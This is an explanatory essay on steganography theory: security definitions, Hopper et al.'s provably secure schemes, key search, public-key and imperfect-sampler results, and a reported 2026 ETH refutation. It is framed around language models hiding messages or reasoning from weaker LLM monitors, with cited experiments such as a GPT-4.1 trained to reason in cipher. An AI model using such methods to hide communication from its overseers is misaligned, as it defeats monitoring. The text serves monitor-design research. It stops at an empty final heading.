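# Weak monitors and strong senders in complexity-theoretic steganography

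## Hidden messages, monitors and the meaning of security

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that nobody notices there is a secret. Encryption, by contrast, keeps the content of a message private but leaves it obvious that something is private. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) recounts how prisoners and soldiers in the Second World War wrote in invisible ink or hid messages in love letters, for instance in the first character of each sentence. Postal censors crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted harmless-looking sentences at random in case they contained hidden messages.

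Some of the senders that researchers now worry about are language models. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) had a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) write out its working on maths problems, and had a model with 3 billion parameters read it. Before the smaller model saw the working, the researchers themselves encoded a growing share of the words in Rot13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Rot13 text is visibly odd, but a capable sender would pick a code that leaves the text looking normal, and it is much less clear whether the smaller model would notice that.

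A mathematical theory of this problem has existed for more than twenty years, and its main results favour the sender. But they assume a very strong monitor that knows exactly how probable every ordinary message is and can use any "reasonable" amount of computing. The 3-billion-parameter reader has neither advantage. A sender who can fool the strong monitor can also fool the weak one, so the proofs still apply. They don't show how much easier hiding becomes when the monitor is weak, or which improvements to a trusted monitor (a model believed to be honest, which does not know the sender's code) would do the most to offset this advantage.

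### The prisoners' problem and a two-word channel

The standard setting comes from Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 described two prisoners planning an escape. A warden reads all their letters and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a code, so they need to write letters that he will let through. Retellings usually omit that Simmons's warden allowed letters because he hoped to slip in forgeries. The prisoners are the sender and receiver, and the warden is the monitor. With AI systems, the sender and receiver may be two models, or one model writing to itself.

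A mathematical treatment has to start by defining an ordinary message. Hopper and colleagues define a *channel* as a probability distribution over whole sequences of messages, which amounts to a distribution for the next message given everything sent before. The history matters because a sequence can look suspicious even when each message in it is normal. Network packets, for example, carry sequence numbers that rise by one each time, so a sender who emitted only odd numbers would stand out. A message can also be something other than text, such as a half-second pause between words.

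As a toy channel, suppose a woman answers questions with "yes" three times in four and "sure" one time in four, choosing each reply independently. These replies are *covertext*. To hide a message, she first encrypts it with a *key*, a secret random string she shares with the receiver, so that its bits look like fair coin flips. She then replies "yes" for each 0 and "sure" for each 1. These new replies are *stegotext*, and about half of them are "yes".

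A monitor who sees one reply and raises an alarm at "sure" does so with probability 1/2 on stegotext and 1/4 on covertext. The difference, 1/4, is the monitor's *advantage*. This is a poor detector, but the sender is careless, so evidence accumulates over many replies. A monitor who sees forty replies and raises an alarm at fifteen or more "sure"s does so on about 96% of stegotexts and 5% of covertexts, for an advantage of about 0.9.

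The channel also limits how much anyone can hide in it. Its *min-entropy* is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of its most likely message, here $-\log_2(3/4)$, or about 0.42 bits per reply. At zero min-entropy, one reply is certain and the sender has no choice of replies. *Provably Secure Steganography*, a 2002 conference paper by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, requires more than one bit of min-entropy in every block of communication. The yes-or-sure channel meets this requirement with blocks of three replies.

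### Two definitions of "secure"

The older of the two standard definitions is Christian Cachin's, and it uses relative entropy. Write $C$ for the covertext distribution and $S$ for the stegotext distribution. Then

$$D(C\,\|\,S)=\sum_x C(x)\,\log\frac{C(x)}{S(x)},$$

which is the average, over ordinary messages, of the logarithm of how much likelier each one is as covertext than as stegotext. A stegosystem (the pair of algorithms that hide and recover the message) is $\varepsilon$-secure if this is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if it is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. The definition contains no monitor, and so no limit on what a monitor may compute. It binds all of them.

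Converting $\varepsilon$ into an alarm rate requires the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of $|S(x)-C(x)|$ over all messages. It equals the largest advantage any monitor can reach. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by $\sqrt{D/2}$, with $D$ computed using natural logarithms. For a single yes-or-sure reply, $D$ is 0.131, so the bound is 0.256, and the true distance is 0.25. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would limit every monitor's advantage to about 0.07. Anwar and colleagues give the best possible accuracy on an even mix of the two kinds of message as $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, which is at most about 53.5% for that $\varepsilon$. They put stegotext first in the relative entropy, the reverse of the order used here. Pinsker's inequality holds in either order, but $D$ for the yes-or-sure reply becomes 0.144. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so a small $\varepsilon$ for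 one reply gives little assurance about a thousand replies.

Hopper and colleagues object that information-theoretic schemes, which aim for security against every monitor, need arbitrarily long shared secrets and assume too simple a model of innocent communication. Under their 2002 definition, a stegosystem is secure if no efficient monitor has more than a negligible advantage in telling stegotext from covertext.

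*Efficient* means running in polynomial time, so the running time stays below some fixed power of the key length $n$. A quantity is *negligible* if, for every $c$, it is smaller than $1/n^c$ once $n is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible but $1/n^{10}$ is not. The usual building block is a *pseudorandom function*, a keyed function that no polynomial-time party without the key can distinguish from a function picked at random, except with negligible advantage. The sender uses it to choose among ordinary messages, and the security proof relies on it.

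The two definitions can disagree completely. *Pseudorandomness and Combinatorial Constructions* (Trevisan, 2018) gives the standard illustration, a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has 1,000, a monitor with unlimited time can list all $2^{128}$ possible outputs and raise an alarm at any string on the list. It catches the generator every time, and a truly random string is on the list with probability at most $2^{-872}$. The generator is therefore insecure by Cachin's standard. But making the list takes $2^{128}$ steps, and if the generator is good, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. According to a theorem in *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography*, there are efficiently constructible pairs of distributions that are statistically far apart but that no efficient test can tell apart exactly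 when there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of cryptography assumes they do.

The terms "efficient" and "negligible" don't specify numbers, which makes them hard to apply to a real monitor. Under the asymptotic definition, a scheme is secure if, for each efficient monitor and each $c$, the monitor's advantage stays under $1/n^c$ once the key length $n$ passes some threshold. That threshold can differ between monitors and can be arbitrarily large. A scheme that any laptop could break at every key length up to 10,000 bits would satisfy the definition if it became unbreakable after that. A monitor that needs $n^{50}$ steps also counts as efficient, even though that is $2^{350}$ steps with a 128-bit key. The 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models each use a fixed amount of computation, so an asymptotic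 statement cannot rank them.

Concrete definitions fix this by allowing specific numbers. Hopper and colleagues define *insecurity* as the largest advantage of any monitor that runs for at most $t$ steps and makes at most $q$ queries, covering at most $l$ bits of hidden message. Trevisan limits the size of the circuit that computes the test. A bound for $t=2^{60}$ covers nine years of work by a 4-gigahertz processor at one step per cycle, or about a second on a machine that does $10^{18}$ steps per second. It does not directly cover a monitor that runs twice as long.

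### A weaker monitor is a smaller set of tests

A single formula limits the advantage of any monitor, strong or weak. Whatever goes on inside a monitor, it amounts to a test $f$ that takes a message and returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability of an alarm. If $F$ is the set of tests that a monitor is able to run, its advantage is at most

$$\max_{f\in F}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{S}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{C}[f]\,\bigr|,$$

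the largest difference in mean test output between stegotext and covertext. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, call this the fooling distance.

If $F$ contains every possible test, the maximum is the total variation distance. Cachin's relative entropy is a different quantity that bounds this distance through Pinsker's inequality. The difference in means is $\sum_x f(x)\,(S(x)-C(x))$, which is largest when $f$ outputs 1 wherever $S(x)$ is larger than $C(x)$ and 0 everywhere else. The maximum is therefore the sum of the positive differences. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences balance, and the positive ones make up half the total absolute difference. A smaller $F$ leaves fewer tests to maximize over, so the maximum for a restricted monitor can never exceed the total variation distance. If $F$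 contains only the polynomial-time tests, the formula gives the complexity-theoretic notion of security.

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) prove in *On Integral Probability Metrics, $\phi$-Divergences and Binary Classification* that the same quantity measures how well a classifier restricted to rules in $F$ can separate the two distributions. Their tests take values from −1 to 1, which doubles the total variation distance, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

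Restricting $F$ can leave a monitor unable to detect stegotext at all. In the "yes" and "sure" example, suppose the sender hides bits in a way that keeps each word at its usual frequency, and sends every word twice to guard against errors. A monitor whose tests each look at a single word sees "yes" three times in four, just as in covertext, so its advantage is zero. A monitor that can compare neighbouring words raises an alarm when the two match. They always match in stegotext but only 5/8 of the time in covertext, which gives an advantage of 3/8. This equals the total variation distance for such pairs, so no test on a pair can do better.

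So "weaker" has a clear meaning when the stronger monitor can run every test the weaker one can. Anwar and colleagues prove a matching result for their own measure, that enlarging a family of decoders never makes it do worse. The tests that real models can run do not nest this neatly, and a model's general capability is at best a rough guide to them. In one of their experiments, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to reason in cipher hid more from GPT-5 than from ordinary GPT-4.1, perhaps because the two GPT-4.1 models shared tendencies.

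### Four ways for a monitor to be weak

The formula also assumes that the monitor has found the best test in $F$. In practice, it may fail to do so for various reasons. People tend to call all of them weakness, but they need different remedies.

Complexity theory addresses monitors with too little compute. A monitor that could list $2^{128}$ strings would win, but none can. Perfect knowledge of ordinary messages does not help, because the monitor still lacks the time to search for the key. A 3-billion-parameter model is short of compute in a more ordinary sense, since it performs fewer operations on each word than the model whose text it reads. Letting it run longer enlarges $F$.

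A shortage of samples limits a monitor separately from a shortage of computing power, and Bun and colleagues show how much the two limits can differ. Deciding whether $n$-bit strings come from the uniform distribution or from one at some fixed total variation distance from it takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ samples, however much computing power the monitor has. For strings of 100 bits, this is about $10^{15}$. But if the monitor only has to find differences that tests in $F$ can detect, about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples suffice, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the difference and $d$ is the VC dimension of $F$, the largest number of messages that its tests can divide into alarms and non-alarms in every possible way. A set of a million tests has a VC dimension of at most 19, so detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about two thousand samples, up to a constant factor. A polynomial number of samples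 is enough even when $F$ contains all tests computable within a given polynomial bound. Finding the best of those tests may still take enormous computing power, so a monitor can have enough samples and be unable to use them.

Suppose a monitor has a poor estimate of the channel and assumes that people ordinarily say "yes" and "sure" equally often. The careless sender described earlier, who uses each word half the time, matches this estimate exactly, while innocent speakers look skewed. If the monitor raises an alarm at fewer than fifteen "sure"s in forty replies, it flags about 95% of innocent speakers and 4% of careless senders. The formal definition takes the absolute value of the difference, so it gives this monitor an advantage of 0.9, because one could reverse its verdicts. But only someone who knows the channel would know to reverse them. To correct its estimate, the monitor needs text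 that it knows contains no hidden messages, not just more text from the suspect.

The theory's most generous assumptions are about what the monitor knows and can do. In Hopper and colleagues' model, the monitor knows the sender's algorithm, chooses the hidden messages, and can sample ordinary messages after any history and even look up their probabilities. The only things it doesn't know are the key and whether anything is hidden. Anwar and colleagues argue that for the reasoning of language models, even a reference distribution can't be obtained. Collecting benign examples requires already being able to tell which ones are benign, and normal reasoning varies so much between models that one model's text may be a bad guide to another's.

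The monitor's last weakness is that it sees only the text. Against a perfectly secure stegosystem, every test of the text has an advantage of zero, whatever the monitor's compute, samples or knowledge of the channel. But the receiver presumably wants the hidden message in order to act on it. Suppose one prisoner learns which of four gates is unguarded and changes her letters in no detectable way, and the other prisoner, who could not otherwise have known, walks straight to that gate. Without a message he would find it one time in four, so a warden who records gates as well as letters has a test with an advantage of 3/4. The formula is unchanged, except that $f$ now takes a longer record as its input. Anwar and colleagues base their whole approach on this, comparing what the receiver gains from a text with what a trusted monitor gains from it. This requires that someone can safely replay the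 message and watch the receiver act on it, and that the effect appears in the observed task before the observation ends.

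## Proofs that hold against every efficient monitor

Hopper and colleagues define detection as a game called the *chosen-hiddentext attack* ("hiddentext" is their word for the hidden message). The monitor queries one of two machines without knowing which. One machine runs the sender's algorithm with a random key. The other ignores the hidden message and returns ordinary messages from the channel. In each query, the monitor submits a hidden message and a history of earlier communication, and the machine returns a sequence of messages. Both machines return sequences of the same length, so the monitor can't use length to tell them apart. The monitor can repeat this with new choices, up to its query limit, before it outputs 1 for stegotext or 0 for covertext.

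The monitor knows everything about the scheme and the channel except the key, and it also chooses the hidden message. This is more power than a real prison warden would have, but a proof against such a monitor also covers every warden who can only guess part of the message. Someone testing an AI system can come fairly close to these conditions by giving the system a secret to pass on and reading what it writes.

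### Hiding one bit

The simplest scheme that Hopper and colleagues prove secure hides a single bit $m$. The sender and receiver share a secret key $K$ and a counter $N$ that can be public. They use a pseudorandom function $F_K$ that turns a counter value and a message into one bit.

To send a bit $m$, the sender draws an ordinary message $d$ from the channel and sends it if $F_K(N,d)=m$. Otherwise the sender draws a second message and sends that one, whatever its bit. The counter $N$ then goes up by one. The receiver applies $F_K$ to each message to read a bit. That bit is often wrong, so the sender repeats the procedure over $\ell$ messages and the receiver takes the majority. If two draws from the channel almost never coincide, each message carries the right bit three times in four, and about twenty messages bring the error down to 1%. The woman who answers only "yes" (three times in four)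 or "sure" needs about 150 replies for the same reliability, because each reply carries the right bit with probability 19/32.

The security proof starts by pretending that the function is truly random, which means that every pair of counter value and message has its own independent coin flip. Write $C(x)$ for the probability of message $x$ in the channel after the current history. The sender can end up sending $x$ in two ways. Either the first draw is $x$ and its coin matches $m$, or the first draw's coin fails to match and the second draw is $x$. The coins are independent of the draws and match half the time, so

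$$\Pr[\text{sender sends }x]=\tfrac12\,C(x)+\tfrac12\,C(x)=C(x).$$

Everything else depends on this lemma. The counter has advanced, so the next message uses fresh coins and the same calculation applies to it whatever came before. The whole sequence therefore has exactly the channel's distribution, and every monitor has an advantage of zero.

The sender can't safely draw a third time. Suppose the woman kept drawing replies until the bit matched, and gave up only after a very long run of failures. Half the time the coins for "yes" and "sure" agree, and she sends "yes" with the usual probability of 3/4. Otherwise only one word has the right bit, and she ends up sending that word, which is equally likely to be "yes" or "sure". She therefore says "yes" with probability $\frac12\cdot\frac34+\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac58$ rather than 3/4, which gives a monitor an advantage of 1/8 from a single reply.

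The guarantee also depends on the counter, which gives each reply its own coins. With two draws and the coins held fixed, the sender sends "yes" 15 times in 16 if only "yes" has the right bit, and 9 times in 16 if only "sure" does. Over all possible coins the rate averages 3/4, and a monitor sees only this average as long as each reply has its own coins. If the counter stuck, a long run of replies hiding the same bit would have an even chance of settling at one of the skewed rates. The game therefore forbids the monitor to make the counter repeat, and a sender whose software resets it loses the guarantee. Such details are easy to get wrong, and the full version of the 2002 paper by Hopper and colleagues corrects a small error in its first construction.

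### From a random function to a keyed one

Nobody can share a truly random function on long messages, since it would be a table with an entry for every possible message at every counter value. A pseudorandom function needs only a short key, and Theorem 1 of Hopper and colleagues bounds what the substitution costs:

$$\mathrm{InSec}_{\text{steg}}(t,q,q)\;\le\;\mathrm{InSec}_{F}(t+qT,\;2q\ell).$$

The left side is the insecurity of the stegosystem for $t$ steps and $q$ queries. The limit $l$ on hidden bits is also $q$ because each query hides one bit. The right side is the largest advantage anyone can have in telling $F_K$ from a truly random function, given $t+qT$ steps and $2q\ell$ evaluations of the function, where $T$ is the time it takes to hide one bit.

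The proof converts any successful monitor $W$ into a successful attack on the function. A tester receives a sealed box containing either $F_K$ or a truly random function. The tester runs $W$ and plays the part of the machine in the game. Whenever $W$ requests a hidden bit, the tester runs the sender's algorithm with the box in place of $F_K$ and passes the resulting messages to $W$. The tester then outputs the same verdict as $W$.

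If the box contains $F_K$, then $W$ receives stegotext. If it contains a random function, then by the lemma $W$ receives text with exactly the distribution of covertext. The tester therefore outputs 1 with the same two probabilities as $W$, so it has the same advantage. It runs $W$ in $t$ steps and hides $q$ bits in at most $qT$ steps, with at most $2\ell$ evaluations per bit because the sender draws at most twice for each message. No tester within those limits has an advantage greater than the right-hand side, so $W$'s advantage can't exceed it either.

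The woman who uses 150 replies per bit needs up to 300,000 evaluations of the function to hide a thousand bits. The function has to withstand a tester who sees all of them, which a good function can do easily.

The argument does not depend on how $W$ works, so $W$ could be a frequency table, a linguist or a language model. $W$ can also have far more computing power than the sender.

### What a stronger monitor gains

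Raising $t$, $q$ or $l$ adds monitors to the allowed set without removing any, so insecurity can't fall. A bound proved against all monitors within some limits therefore also holds against weaker monitors with smaller limits.

The same bound limits how much improving a monitor can help. If insecurity is at most $\varepsilon$ at some generous limit, every monitor within that limit has an advantage between 0 and $\varepsilon$, so replacing the worst with the best gains at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-40}$ at $2^{80}$ steps. A monitor that goes from $2^{40}$ steps to a million times as many is still within the limit, and its advantage rises by less than one in a trillion.

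If a strong monitor catches a real sender noticeably more often than a weak one does, and both monitors are within the theorem's limits, one of the theorem's premises must be false for that sender. The key may not be random, or the counter may repeat. The sender may not be drawing perfectly from the channel, which Hopper and colleagues call the weakest point of all their constructions. The pseudorandom function may also be breakable, perhaps with help from the channel. If a channel's ordinary messages contained solutions to hard mathematical problems, a monitor could use them to break it. Hopper and colleagues rule out such channels by assumption and expect this to cause no trouble in practice.

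Nobody has proved that any pseudorandom function is unbreakable, and AI systems have become good at attacking cryptography. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke six to twelve of the full-strength schemes in the second tier of CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark of 191 tasks.

### Searching for the key

One attack works on any stegosystem with a short enough key. The monitor chooses a message, asks the machine to hide it, and decodes the resulting text with one key after another. It raises an alarm if any key gives back the message.

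Suppose the key has $k$ bits, the monitor tries $t$ different keys, and the sender repeats each bit often enough that the right key always recovers the message. On stegotext, the monitor tries the right key with probability $t/2^k$. On covertext, any one key produces a given $l$-bit message by chance with probability $2^{-l}$, so the probability of a false alarm is at most $t/2^l$. If the hidden message is twenty bits longer than the key, this bound is less than a millionth of $t/2^k$. The monitor's advantage is therefore about $t/2^k$, which reaches 1 when it tries every key.

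A monitor that can make $2^{40}$ trials (about a trillion) has an advantage of $2^{-88}$, or about $3\times10^{-27}$, against a 128-bit key. If the two prisoners had no source of random bits and instead agreed on one of $2^{20}$ (about a million) ways of wording their letters, the same monitor could try every wording about a million times, and its advantage would be almost 1.

| Keys the monitor can try | 20-bit codebook | 60-bit key | 128-bit key |
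|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ | $0.001$ | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-118}$ |
| $2^{20}$ | about 1 | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-108}$ |
| $2^{40}$ | about 1 | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-88}$ |
| $2^{60}$ | about 1 | about 1 | $2^{-68}$ |

Increasing the number of trials from a thousand to a million makes a nearly useless monitor nearly perfect against the codebook, but it makes no practical difference against the 128-bit key. Extra computing power helps only when the number of trials approaches the number of keys.

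The two models from the Rot13 experiment are far from that point for a 128-bit key. By the usual rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads. Reading a thousand tokens therefore takes the 3-billion-parameter model about $2^{42}$ operations and the 14-billion-parameter model about $2^{45}$. Even if each operation could test a key, which is far too generous an assumption, their advantages would be $2^{-86}$ and $2^{-83}$. By contrast, Rot13 is one of 25 ways to shift the alphabet, so its key has fewer than five bits, and any monitor that tries shifts will find it.

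A large number of keys does not by itself make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet has $26!$ keys, or about $2^{88}$, yet people solve such ciphers by hand in newspaper puzzles by counting letters. Every scheme is open to key search, and the premise about the pseudorandom function amounts to assuming that no efficient attack does much better.

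The monitor also needs enough text. Suppose it can try all $2^{20}$ codebook entries but sees only a 20-bit hidden message. On covertext, there is a 63% probability that at least one entry produces the chosen message by chance, so the monitor's advantage falls to 0.37. With a 30-bit message, its advantage is above 0.99. With a 10-bit message, about a thousand entries fit any text, so the monitor always raises an alarm and its advantage is about zero. More computing power wouldn't help, since the monitor has already tried every entry.

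### Where computing power never helps

When hidden messages are short compared with the key, perfect security is possible, meaning that even a monitor with unlimited time gains no advantage. The lemma gives such a scheme if the two parties share a table of the random coin flips themselves and use each row once. On the yes-or-sure channel, each reply takes two flips, so sending one hidden bit over 150 replies uses 300 secret bits.

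*Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2009) comes close to this with much shorter keys. A sender who draws at most twice for each of $\lambda$ messages evaluates the function in at most $2\lambda$ places, so the function needs to look random only on each set of $2\lambda$ places. Some families of functions do this almost exactly with fairly short keys. To hide $n$ bits, the parties need a key whose length is proportional to $n$ plus the logarithm of the number of possible messages. They can match the channel as closely as they like, though not perfectly, by adding about two key bits each time they halve the functions' deviation from true randomness. The paper defines insecurity as a maximum over monitors with unlimited time.

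The key can be used for only one message. To hide more than the key allows, Kiayias and colleagues stretch a short shared seed with a pseudorandom generator. A monitor with unlimited time can then try every seed, so security is again only computational. Two AI systems that start from one short secret therefore can't exchange hidden messages indefinitely with security that holds against unlimited computing power.

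### Where unlimited computing power always wins

In the public-key version of the problem, the sender and receiver have never met and share no secret. In *Public-Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper give the example of a government employee who wants to leak a story to a newspaper reporter. The reporter can publish a public key every day without raising suspicion, and the employee uses it to hide a message that only the reporter can read.

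The employee first encrypts the secret message under the public key, using a scheme whose output looks like random bits. For each encrypted bit, she draws ordinary messages until a publicly known function gives that bit. Repeated drawing made the one-bit scheme unsafe because a random function may split the channel's messages unevenly between 0 and 1. It is safe here if the public function splits them almost evenly and the encrypted bits look like fair coin flips. No function of a single "yes" or "sure" gives an even enough split, but a function of a block of replies can. For example, the number of "sure"s in twenty replies is even with a probability within $2^{-21}$ of one half.

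Their security bound has the same shape as Theorem 1, with an extra term:

$$\mathrm{InSec}_{\text{steg}}(t,q,l)\;\le\;\mathrm{InSec}_{\text{enc}}(t+O(kl),\,q,\,l)+L\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the insecurity of the encryption scheme. In the second term, $L$ is the number of encrypted bits and $\varepsilon$ is how far the public function is from an even split. For 2,000 encrypted bits and blocks of twenty replies, $L\varepsilon$ is about 0.001. The second term doesn't depend on the monitor's running time, so the first term is the only reason to build a faster monitor.

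With unlimited time, though, the monitor always wins. It runs the receiver's key-generation program on every possible random input until the program produces the published public key, then uses the secret key generated with it to decode the text. This works even for short messages, because the monitor needs only the public key to find the secret one. If the monitor chose twenty hidden bits, its advantage is already close to 1. Public-key steganography therefore gets all of its security from limits on the monitor's computing power, and von Ahn and Hopper call it impossible in the information-theoretic sense.

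They also show that two strangers can agree on a secret key while a monitor reads their messages. Each picks a secret number, computes a public value from it, and hides that value in ordinary messages. Each then combines the other's value with their own number, and both arrive at the same key. A monitor who sees both sides' messages can't efficiently tell this key from a random one, assuming that a standard problem in number theory (the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem) is hard. The strangers can then use the key in a shared-key scheme. Unless they have some hint that an exchange is under way, they have to assume that it is and check afterwards.

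The same tools can also help a monitor. Von Ahn and Hopper point out that the developer of steganography software could build in a backdoor that nobody can detect from the program's inputs and outputs. With enough intercepted messages, the developer could recognise the program's users. This would work because the developer holds a secret, and it would take very little computing power.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about harmful prompts, which depends on the filter being weaker than the model it protects. Under a cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

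### Why these schemes need one-way functions

If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, and the one-bit scheme is secure in every channel that has enough min-entropy and that the sender can sample. Hopper and colleagues also prove the converse, by showing that anyone who can sample the channel can turn a secure stegosystem into a pseudorandom generator, and so into a one-way function.

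The argument compares two pairs. In the first, a random message of $k^2$ bits is paired with an unrelated covertext, so someone who reads the covertext is still uncertain about all $k^2$ bits. In the second, the message is paired with a stegotext that hides it under a $k$-bit key. The key and the stegotext together determine the message, so someone who reads the stegotext has only about $k$ bits of uncertainty left. No efficient monitor can tell the pairs apart, so the second looks as random as the first even though it contains much less randomness. An older theorem converts a program whose output looks more random than it is into a pseudorandom generator. This comparison assumes that the covertext and stegotext are about equally random. If they aren't, the difference in their randomness can be used to build the generator instead.

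This argument requires hidden messages longer than the key, so it doesn't cover the one-time scheme of Kiayias and colleagues. It holds even without the full chosen-hiddentext game, for a monitor that sees a single text and is told the hidden message without having chosen it. The sender therefore still needs one-way functions when the monitor has fewer privileges, provided that the monitor can still be any efficient algorithm.

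### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Deciding whether there is a key under which a text decodes to a given message is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P equals NP, these problems are also easy to solve, one-way functions don't exist, and an efficient monitor can detect any scheme that hides long messages under a short key. News about the hardness of NP problems is therefore relevant here, and there was a lot of it in October 2026.

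The best-known NP problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that there is a constant $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. OpenAI refuted it. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on his blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm takes about

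$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, times a polynomial in the size of the input, and the exponent grows more slowly than $cn$ for every $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is a second refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

Theorem 1 is unaffected because it assumes a pseudorandom function and doesn't use the hypothesis. The new running time also grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, so the algorithm doesn't count as efficient, and the asymptotic definition doesn't cover a monitor that uses it.

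To use the algorithm for key search, even a monitor with a great deal of time would first have to write the search as a 3-SAT problem, which makes the problem much bigger. Fortnow makes this point about Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman, for which the refutation gives nothing new. In the one-bit scheme, each evaluation of the function yields one bit, so determining a 128-bit key takes at least 128 evaluations. If each evaluation depends on the whole key, it takes at least 127 logic gates. A straightforward translation needs a variable for every gate, or more than 16,000 variables in total, and real pseudorandom functions would need far more. With the hidden constant set to one, the exponent in the new running time is then above 10,000, compared with 128 for trying every key.

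The algorithm is worse than even these figures suggest. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm differs from exhaustive search only on inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

The refutation does weaken the support for some claims about key length. The hypothesis can no longer be used to argue that searching for a $k$-bit key must take $2^{ck}$ steps, though that claim may still be true. For schemes where checking a key takes only a constant number of gates per key bit, the claim is false for large enough keys, and the parties would need somewhat longer keys for the same protection. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, so its refutation is also a reason for caution about other unproved assumptions, including the existence of one-way functions.

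P versus NP is still open, as Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. He doubts that any version of the new algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use. AI has done so much of what people hoped to get from a proof that P equals NP that he is running out of examples of what such a proof would add. The one he still names is breaking codes.

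## Proofs for senders with an imperfect model of ordinary messages

The proofs of Hopper and colleagues assume that the sender can draw an ordinary message after any history, with exactly the right probabilities, as often as she likes. They call the source of these messages the channel oracle, and they warn that their proofs "only hold under the assumption that the channel oracle is perfect". The oracle might be a person or a camera pointed at a complicated scene. Few people can write ten independent versions of the same letter, and a real warden would exploit that limitation.

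An imperfect sampler makes stegotext differ from covertext in ways that no key can hide. Only some monitors will detect the difference, so security now depends on the monitor's strength.

### A sampler that forgets

For a long time, people hid messages in the last bit of each pixel's value because those bits looked random. Moskowitz, Longdon and Chang then showed that the last bit is strongly correlated with the first. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich (2006), in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, use this case to motivate a general model of missed correlations, in which the sender's sampler depends on only the last $\alpha$ messages.

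Suppose a woman says "yes" three times in four and "sure" otherwise, but never says "sure" twice in a row. After a "yes", she says "sure" one time in three, which gives these frequencies. A sender who imitates her with $\alpha=0$ gets the frequency of each word right but sometimes writes "sure, sure". A monitor that checks forty replies for this repetition finds it in about 88% of stegotexts and in no covertext.

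Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich measure the sampler's error with a simpler game. The monitor sees $n$ messages. The first $n-1$ come from the channel, and the last comes from either the channel or the forgetful sampler. $\mathrm{InSec}_{\text{mem}}(t,n)$ is the largest advantage any monitor can reach in $t$ steps. In the example it is 1/8, which a monitor reaches by raising an alarm when the last two replies match.

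They then give the forgetful sampler to the public-key scheme of von Ahn and Hopper. Their Theorem 2 bounds the insecurity from above:

$$\mathrm{InSec}_{\text{steg}}(t,q,n)\le\mathrm{InSec}_{\text{enc}}(t+O(kn),q,n)+n\,\mathrm{InSec}_{\text{mem}}(t+O(n),n)+L\varepsilon.$$

Theorem 3 bounds it from below:

$$\mathrm{InSec}_{\text{steg}}(t+O(1),1,n)\ge\mathrm{InSec}_{\text{mem}}(t,n)-\mathrm{InSec}_{\text{enc}}(t+O(kn),1,n)-n\varepsilon.$$

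The encryption and $\varepsilon$ terms are the same kind as in the bound for a perfect sampler, and a good scheme keeps them small. That leaves the memory term. The upper bound multiplies it by $n$ because the sampler can go wrong at every message. The lower bound holds because the monitor can take any test that recognises the forgetful sampler and apply it to the sender's text. (The proof passes over the fact that the simpler game replaces only the last message, whereas the sender forgets throughout. Repairing this costs at most a factor of two, for a monitor that can run the forgetful sampler itself.)

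The two bounds can be far apart. If the other terms are negligible, the bounds on the insecurity for two of the woman's replies are 1/8 and 1/4, and the true value is 1/8. For forty replies, the upper bound is 5, which is uninformative because insecurity cannot exceed 1, and the true value is at least 0.88.

The memory term depends on how much text the monitor sees. If the monitor sees only the first $\alpha+1$ messages of a conversation, the sampler's limited memory has had no effect yet, so the monitor has nothing to detect. The term also depends on the monitor's running time. Suppose every tenth message ends with a check code computed from the previous nine messages by a pseudorandom function, and the sender doesn't have the key. A sender with limited memory would make up the codes at random. No efficient monitor without the key could detect this, but a monitor with unlimited time and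 enough messages could search for the key and then check the codes.

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich weaken the monitor by not letting it choose the history, so every text it requests starts from the beginning of a conversation. They do this because a scheme that withstood chosen histories would itself be a good sampler for any history, and they are studying the case where nobody has such a sampler.

For some channels, the sender's model may need no memory of what was already sent. A sender can photograph a still scene many times, getting pictures that differ only slightly, through noise. The sender then cuts them into 8-by-8-pixel tiles and assembles a composite by choosing, for each position, a version of the tile that carries the right bit. This scheme is secure if and only if no efficient monitor can tell the tiles from independent ones. Petrowski and colleagues built a similar system for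 JPEG images but did not analyze its security.

### A channel where forgetting one message is fatal

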